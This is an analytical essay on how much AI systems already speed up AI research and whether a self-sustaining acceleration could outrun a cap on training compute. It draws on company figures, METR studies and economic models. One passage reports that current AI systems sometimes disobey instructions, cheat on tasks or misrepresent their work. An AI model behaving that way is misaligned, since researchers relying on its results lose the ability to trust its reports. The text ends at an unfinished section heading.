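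It is unclear how far skill in checkable fields carries over to other fields. Guo and colleagues tested their model before and after a training stage focused on reasoning. Its score on the AIME math exam rose from 59 to 74 percent. On two tests of how much people would like its answers, its score rose by about 6 points on one and fell by about 4 on the other. This suggests limited transfer, though such tests partly measure style, and a model that reasons better might still give better advice.

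AI research falls somewhere in the middle. Chan and colleagues describe it as mainly digital work with many clear measures of success, in which AI agents can quickly test whether a change helps. Their description best fits work that takes little time or compute to check, such as making models faster to run, and fits the development of new training methods less well. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and their model improved much less there than in mathematics. Software engineering resembles most AI research more closely than competition mathematics does.

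It is harder still to check whether someone has chosen a good research question. But every finished experiment shows whether an idea worked, and AI companies have records of many experiments. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. A company that ran many automated experiments could use the results to train this judgement too.

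## How much AI research AI systems already do

The speed of any drift under a ceiling, and the chance of self-sustaining acceleration, depend partly on how much AI research AI systems can already do.

A company can measure the share of its research work that AI does, estimate how much more its staff get done with AI, or measure how much faster its models improve. These figures can be very different. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took people as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

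*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence is too thin to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It notes that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy information that AI companies choose to release.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

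Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would probably never have spent four years on this, so the fixes did not speed up development of the next model by four years.

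Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

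Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The rise may also look larger than the improvement behind it. Suppose a task counts as AI-led if people step in fewer than five times. If the typical number of interventions fell from six to four, AI could go from leading almost none of the work to leading most of it, even though the systems had become only somewhat more independent.

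OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents were by mid-August running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

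These figures show that researchers find agents useful, but not how useful. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than such measures suggest.

Anthropic published similar figures in October. Its agents' total working hours passed those of its staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that staff were directing ran for six times as many hours as those staff worked, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. A Russian report on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), notes that these hours measure computation and tool use, which need not produce anything of value. It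 adds that beginners fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. A change in hiring is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it commits the company to more, but Anthropic was growing and reorganising at the same time, so AI may not be the main cause of the change.

### How often people still step in

Among tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half of those that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in roughly the first half of 2026 involved at least one human intervention. This figure leaves out tasks that failed or had an unclear outcome, so the share of all such tasks that agents finished without help was even lower.

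High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That is weak evidence about how much planning they do, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. But the small share fits OpenAI's description, in which people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

At Anthropic, agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week. Anthropic also describes human code review as a new bottleneck.

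This waiting limits what agents do now but leaves a lot of room for later gains. If an agent waits for 80 percent of a session, removing the waits would let it finish in a fifth of the time, even if it worked no faster. A company could get part of this gain by having AI check more of the work. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on past code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website. That rate makes it a useful extra check but is much too low for it to replace human reviewers.

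People also need to step in less often. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded without correction on 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

### Tests with a fixed task

Tests that give every model the same task avoid the problem of a changing workload. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

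Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training runs would speed up less. Comparing the models is more informative, and it shows rapid improvement. But the task is unusually well suited to AI because it has a fixed goal and gives a quick, exact score.

Another experiment gave agents more freedom. Teams of Claude agents proposed and tested their own ideas and shared their findings while working on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week, while the Claude agents reached 97 percent.

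The agents took 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as long, so the result does not show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. The agents' solution also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiment is good evidence that agents can do useful research once someone has turned a question into a score, which is often a difficult part of the work.

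Anthropic has tried to test research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It favored the model's choice 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview.

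These percentages overstate the models' judgement because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers chose badly at one decision in ten and well at the rest, a model with these two success rates would make a better choice than they did only about 24 percent of the time. The improvement between models is still a reason to expect better judgement from later ones.

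Tests by other researchers also give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. In one study, experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. A 2026 study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. They call it an early proof of concept. They also note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so their results take a lot of work to verify.

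### How much more people get done

A randomised trial is the best way to find out how much AI speeds people up, because it compares similar work done with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The systems in the trial are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of AI today. But it is still a strong reason to distrust people's own estimates of the speedup, which make up most of the later evidence.

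| Source | What the figure measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Measured time on real tasks | 0.84× |
| METR's survey, May 2026 | Technical workers' own estimates | 1.4× to 2× |
| Redwood Research | Outside estimate for Anthropic staff | 1.55× |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | Median of 130 research staff | About 4× |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Highest informal answers | Up to 12× |

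In Anthropic's March poll, staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was a fourfold gain. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed-up much lower, at about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. These figures describe how much faster people would have to work to provide the same benefit as the AI. They are guesses, and Redwood Research has low confidence in them. Part of the gap could come from measuring different things, since someone can produce four times as much code or analysis without their research going four times as fast. But Redwood Research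 also thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would put the speed-up closer to 1.5 than to 4.

METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Bad surveys can therefore support false reassurance as well as exaggerated claims of progress.

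A true figure between 1.5 and 2 seems more likely than 4 for spring 2026. The outside estimate and METR's survey are both in or near that range, and the trial showed that people can overestimate the benefit even on tasks they have just finished. But the range depends entirely on judgement and self-report, and newer models have come out since.

### Whether the models are improving faster

METR has since tried to measure the effect on progress itself. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to interviews with staff and to information about training, compute and unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes the study. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated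 that the pace in October 2026 was 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR concluded that growth in compute did not explain the acceleration and attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research, though it considers that figure highly uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so using AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. METR found that AI was helping mainly as an assistant to researchers, but saw signs that autonomous work could soon matter more.

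METR's assessment is more relevant than any count of code or agent hours, because it measures improvement in the models. It also comes from an outside organisation, but readers have to take much of it on trust, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help competitors. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a financial interest in how investors saw its progress.

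The index may exaggerate the general improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. METR notes that the estimate could instead be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

Even if the pace of progress nearly doubled and then never rose again, the change would matter for a ceiling, because a year's progress at the old rate would take just over six months. A cap on training compute would slow progress, but researchers would still have their AI tools, so capability could rise faster than progress before 2025 would lead us to expect.

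### Whether the help is enough for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI helps research enough for progress to speed up by itself. They express the strength of the feedback loop as a product:

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency

If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining. The middle term is the proportional increase in total research effort when AI gains one point on the ECI. The paper has almost no direct evidence for this term, so it calculates how large the term would have to be for the product to exceed 1 and compares the result with what Anthropic's staff report.

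Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return to research, r, of 1. The efficiency figure comes from the 2024 estimate for pretraining. They base the figure for research effort on estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They do not know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They leave out growth in AI labour because they assume its share of spending is still low.

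The last term is 6.5, the relation between effective compute and the ECI that appeared earlier.

With these values, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. For example, the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have needed to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

For the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain per point was

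4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. To reach the threshold on average, the same 16 points would have had to make research about twelve times as productive.

The 9 percent estimate is weak because it combines the fourfold figure for people who used Mythos Preview with the 16-point lead of a different model, Opus 4.8. The starting point is also uncertain. If AI at first slowed people down as much as it did in METR's trial, the gain per point would be about 10 percent.

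A more serious problem is that the poll measured how much more people got done. Total research effort increases by less, because it also depends on compute for experiments, which faster workers do not create. Researchers' pay is, by one estimate, about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes to research in proportion to that share, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The gain per ECI point is then 3 percent.

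The next table shows how the strength of the loop changes with the speed-up in research effort and the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The figures come from the formula above and keep the other assumptions, including that research effort triples each year.

| Speed-up over 16 ECI points | 3× efficiency a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
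| 4× | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |

Only one combination exceeds 1, at 1.18, and it is doubtful. It requires the full fourfold speed-up and a tenfold yearly gain, and at 6.5 points per log unit, that gain leaves almost no room for growth in training compute. At 5 points per log unit, the 1.18 falls to 0.91. Although the data are poor, the loop was therefore probably too weak on average over this period.

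Another method, which does not use staff surveys, gives a similar result. Estimates from 2023 imply that one more ECI point is as useful as having about 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. To get the effect on total research effort, Cunningham and colleagues would multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. No company publishes that share. If it were 10 percent, an extra ECI point would raise total effort by 1.5 to 3 percent. Even with the 30 percent estimate, the share would have to be about half to reach the threshold.

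The share of AI research done by AI systems is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. As companies spend more of their budgets on AI systems that do research, each improvement in those systems affects more of the work, which is one reason to expect the feedback loop to get stronger.

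Cunningham and colleagues also think that an extra unit of capability now helps research more than it used to. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was of much use to them. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. Suppose research became twice as productive over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but the gain over the last four would be about 19 percent per point, which is already above the threshold.

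The twelvefold speed-up that some Anthropic employees reported in October 2026 does not show that this has happened. It was the highest answer in an informal poll, and METR found at the same time that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

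## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

Up to mid-2026, AI probably helped researchers too little for progress to speed up by itself. That could change as AI takes over more of the work. But even a much larger research workforce may achieve little if each advance takes far more effort than the last.

### Why chips needed ever more researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked how much progress a given amount of research produces. They divided the growth rate of an output, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, by the research effort behind it, measured by spending. This ratio fell in fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

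The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so research effort had to grow by about 7 percent a year just to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli's examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data, both large, easy gains that nobody can make again.

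The chip figures don't show that AI research must slow down too. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r, the number of doublings in output for each doubling of research effort, was about 5. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated greatly, even though ideas were getting harder to find. It stayed steady because better chips do not produce more chip designers.

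This r of 5 is too high to apply to AI labour. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and his co-authors counted spending on equipment as well as on people, and that r is lower if only labour grows. A transistor count also overstates how good a chip is. But the example shows that research productivity can fall while r is above 1.

The other difference is how fast the workforce can grow. Chan and colleagues estimate that, under full automation, today's efficiency gains would expand the AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The US researcher population took seven decades to grow that much.

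### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate r for AI by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort over the same years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the most direct estimates. It covers three areas of AI research and measures effort by the number of people publishing papers in each. Its central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9.

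| Area | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and only barely. Language models are the most relevant of the three, so this is some evidence for acceleration. However, the intervals cover only the uncertainty within the statistical model, which may itself be biased.

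The most serious bias for anyone considering a ceiling comes from the growth in computing power throughout the period. Suppose researchers and their compute both doubled, and efficiency doubled 1.89 times. If half the gain came from the extra compute, r for the researchers alone is about 0.95. Some inventions, such as transformers, also help only in larger training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower than the historical estimates if compute were fixed or grew slowly.

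Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates cover only pretraining and leave out the gains from post-training and better scaffolds. They also leave out any extra benefit from having more capable researchers rather than more researchers.

Counting authors could bias r either way, because it leaves out people at AI companies who never publish and engineers in neighbouring fields whose tools make training faster. If efficiency rose fourfold while the number of authors doubled, r would appear to be 2, but if the whole workforce had grown fourfold, r would be only 1. If the number of uncounted workers grew more slowly than the number of authors, the estimate of r would be too low.

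Existing estimates also mostly measure progress by how much compute it takes to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute a trained model needs to run. Nobody knows whether research reduces the two at similar rates. Ho and Whitfill themselves say the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson nevertheless argued in their March 2025 paper for Forethought that r is probably high enough for acceleration, because software has improved faster than the research workforce has grown. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, and the number of words a dollar buys from a model of fixed quality has doubled about every 3.6 months since late 2021. The 8-month figure leaves out post-training, while the 3.6-month figure also reflects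 cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for both training and running a model.

Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, doubling about every 10 months. Dividing 10 by 6 gives an r of about 1.7. But the 95 percent interval for the doubling time of training efficiency alone runs from 5 to 14 months, which would put r anywhere from 0.7 to 2. The staff figures also mostly cover the years after ChatGPT's release, when companies were hiring unusually fast.

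Eth and Davidson also cite a separate analysis of computer algorithms in general, which gives more reason for caution. Over several decades, about a quarter of algorithm types took less than a year, on average, to double in efficiency on very large problems. Almost half hardly improved at all. AI software has clearly been in the fast group so far, but a field can have a high r for years and then run out of improvements.

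### A simulation with a limit on software

How far an acceleration could go therefore depends on how much better software can get. Davidson and Tom Houlden included this in a simulation, which they describe in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It begins when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Compute stays fixed from then on. The simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

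| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r, allowing for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace from doubling AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The immediate speed-up is far smaller than 900-fold because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour accounts for half of software progress, so thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 30^0.5, or about 5.5, times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only about 2.8, because parallel work overlaps. The combined speed-up is about 15 times. A survey of five AI researchers implied about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have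 made some of the easiest improvements.

Their median r of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments to an estimate for computer vision:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More capable AI is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Post-training also improves AI | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
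| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Several of these steps change the estimate by more than the gap between the final figure and the threshold of 1. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is based on toy machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the same chain would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump. The chain is a reasonable way to set out the considerations, but its result is not much better than an informed guess that r is near 1.

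The distance to the limits is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden base their estimate on human learning. A person's brain does roughly 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession, and they assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 operations. That suggests AI training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matches human learning. To allow for errors in both figures, they use a range from 100 times to a million times.

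They then ask how much learning could improve beyond the human level. People don't live long enough to see much data, and they spend most of that time on things unrelated to their work. The brain also has physical limits, such as slow signals between distant parts. Multiplying estimates for seven such factors gives a further gain of 10^4 to 10^14, but they lower the top of that range to 10^10 because some of the factors may overlap. The total gain is 10^6 to 10^16, or 6 to 16 years of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

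These are enormous extrapolations. The largest historical gain that Davidson and Houlden cite is about a 100-fold reduction, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2. Multiplying many uncertain factors can also produce a very large number even if each factor seems modest. But AI would plateau naturally at expert level only if there were almost no room left for improvement. That is unlikely, because people reach expert level with far less computation than AI is likely to need.

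In 57 percent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in 18 percent, at least ten years did. This progress includes what larger training runs used to contribute, so three years of it requires about six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden round the first figure to 60 percent and say that nobody should trust the exact numbers. The percentages depend on ranges that they chose largely by guesswork.

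Acceleration plays a smaller part in the result than the paper's title suggests. At the median values, each doubling of software quality takes about 97 percent as long as the one before. The simulation also makes r fall steadily as software nears its limits, so r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there. Most of the progress comes from the initial eightfold jump in pace. If that pace held steady for a year, it would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress.

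The jump would matter even if r were well below 1. By their formula, with r starting at 0.6 and the other inputs at their medians, the first year would bring about three years' worth of software progress, even though growth would be slowing throughout. Someone who expects a ceiling to hold therefore has to doubt the initial speed-up as well as the later acceleration.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

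Tadepalli's model starts at an earlier stage, when people still do some of the research. It produces a lasting acceleration only if the returns to capability (taking over more research tasks) and to efficiency (doing more work per chip) are both above 1. His October 2026 paper estimates both returns from recent data.

The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research labour. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth and gets about 2.5 times a year, while research labour grew about 2.4 times a year. On a logarithmic scale these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is

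0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

The capability return is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. From the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

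He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges:

| Return | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations. In another 37 percent, only the efficiency return fell short of 1. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the evidence is poor.

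The efficiency return depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is right. The most relevant of his four sources measures how fast the cost of running openly available models has fallen on a science test, after removing the effect of better hardware. Used alone, it gives a return of 1.36. Another source gives only 0.1 when used alone, because it counts only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to work equally well at any scale, about 9 percent a year. If most efficiency gains depend on growing training runs, a cap would make runaway growth very unlikely in this model, however many tasks AI took over.

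The capability return looks safer, but METR chose its tasks for testing AI, and they may not represent AI research, since real projects may include many more very long tasks. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, the return falls from 3.45 to about 1.4. If, in addition, more work on one task cannot make up at all for less work on another, it falls to about 0.5. So it is possible, though less likely on these data, that people's share of the work shrinks too slowly.

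Tadepalli's more useful finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of simulations. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. At his main estimate, reducing the efficiency return by about 6 percent would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, but his interval is so wide that nobody could know whether that reduction was enough.

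The model omits compute for experiments, which may make acceleration look too likely. Another simplification may make it look too unlikely. The model treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely a cheaper way to do the same task, although better choices might speed up research much more than cheaper labour would.

### Low-hanging fruit

All these models treat research progress as a stock of interchangeable units. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by METR researchers Cunningham and Shetty (2026), instead compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while people pick more slowly but can reach the top.

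Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. Let P and Q be the amounts of search that people and agents have done, adjusted for how quickly each finds improvements. The share that nobody has found yet is

h × e^(−P−Q) + (1 − h) × e^(−P)

The first term covers the low branches, where people and the agent can both search, and the second covers the high branches, where only people can. Suppose 60 percent of the apples are within the agent's reach and people have already picked half of the apples at every height. Of the original apples, 30 percent remain on the low branches and 20 percent on the high ones. The agent can quickly pick most of the 30 percent, but it can't reach the other 20 percent however long it works. A taller robot that could reach 80 percent of the original apples would leave only 10 percent on branches it couldn't reach.

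An agent's value depends on what other agents have already done. In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty judged from a loose reading of the evidence that agents could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the agent twice would not double the improvement. After the agents finish, people start from a better algorithm but improve it at the same proportional rate as before.

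The public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible provides some evidence. Competitors have set 77 records since May 2024, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human invention, an optimiser called Muon, reduced the time by 21 percent, and several developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two improvements from AI systems reduced the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. Separately, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to his own training code over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of these improvements, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

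This comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because people made their discoveries when more of the easy improvements were still available. Google's AlphaEvolve has also found more valuable improvements, including a 23 percent speed-up in an important program for training Gemini, Google's family of models. The evidence also predates the current generation of models. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had solved the easiest Erdős problems and that a big advance in the models might allow it to solve a few more. GPT-6 Astra has since solved a few more, as the theoretical model would predict.

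In a second version of the model, the robot eats the apples and grows. Each improvement makes the next generation of agents more capable, which brings more improvements within reach. Growth sustains itself without human help only if the improvements are dense enough at the agent's current height. For example, suppose growing by one unit brings two new improvements within reach. If each adds 0.4 units of height, the next step is 0.8 units, the steps keep shrinking, and total growth approaches five units, including the first. If each adds 0.6 units, every step is larger than the last.

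Unlike the standard growth law, this version allows a true plateau. If agents reach a level where useful improvements are scarce, their growth can stop until people find a way past it. But Cunningham and Shetty describe this version as only a proof of concept and do not estimate how the improvements are distributed. Tadepalli also notes that they treat AI labour as abundant, so the model leaves out any benefit from making it cheaper.

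The argument that research gets harder as the easy improvements are used up better explains why AI might be slow to reach human level than why it would stay there. Once AI agents can make every improvement that people can, the harder ones no longer limit them, and their work adds to people's work at every level of difficulty. Growth past that point depends on how many improvements are just beyond human ability. Nobody has found those, so the history of human research cannot show whether there are many.

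### Messy research and rising complexity

In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay in Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives more practical reasons to doubt an explosion. He thinks better data drives most algorithmic progress and that finding it is messy work. Researchers study examples, develop hunches and sometimes risk a large training run on a hunch. While working on the Tülu 3 model, Lambert and his colleagues found, without looking for it, that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. An agent that tries to raise one score at a time might never have tested those examples.

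Lambert also expects growing complexity to slow progress. GPT-4 answered every question with a single model, whereas later systems add search, memory and tools for running code. The more parts a system has, the less improving one of them changes the whole. He adds that progress has followed the growth of computing power too closely for a loop of software improvements to explain it.

A commenter on Lambert's essay who thinks an explosion is likely replied that the forecasts Lambert criticises assume AI that is better than people at all of research, including the messy parts. That is a fair point about such AI, but it does not show that developers can build it soon. Training on tasks with exact scores might produce excellent engineers long before it produces good judges of data.

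Some of Lambert's evidence now looks weaker. He doubted that companies would give AI researchers much compute, but OpenAI's internal use of coding models grew 100-fold as a share of its research compute in six months. He also saw no acceleration in measured abilities, but METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic that growth in compute does not explain. His argument about data has held up better. Anthropic's own tests suggest that Claude's judgement is improving but still much worse than that of researchers who are on the right track.

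### What each account predicts under a cap

Governments could cap training runs when AI reaches expert level but leave companies free to use it in research. Davidson and Houlden's median inputs imply that algorithms would then become ten times as efficient in about three months. Even with their lowest initial speed-up and no acceleration afterwards, this would take about a year. A tenfold gain is worth roughly a year of recent progress at the frontier, so AI would soon pass expert level in either case.

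Tadepalli's main estimate puts growth close to the line between slowing down and speeding up. If efficiency kept growing at his rate of 2.5 times a year, a tenfold gain would take two and a half years. This leaves out any initial jump from using many more AI researchers, so the gain would probably come sooner at a company whose AI already matches its staff.

Cunningham and Shetty's model predicts a burst of improvements followed by a return to the pace of human research, provided that the agents are still less capable than the best human researchers and the burst does not make them much more capable. Evaluators could check this when a company doubles its spending on agents while keeping the same AI model. If the extra spending yields almost nothing new, the agents have already found nearly all the improvements they can.

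A ceiling would be most likely to hold on Lambert's view, because if progress depends mainly on growing compute, a cap removes its main cause. Gundlach and colleagues found gains of 1.5 times a year for small-scale research, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take almost six years. Capability would still rise slowly, and better data could speed this up, since a cap on training runs does not stop developers from improving their training data.

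## Whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold progress back

A large workforce of AI researchers could propose far more improvements than a company could test. Testing takes a lot of compute because a method's effect on a small model is an unreliable guide to its effect on a large one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, training on human feedback and training for long reasoning would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but both became very important for much larger models.

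### Where research compute goes

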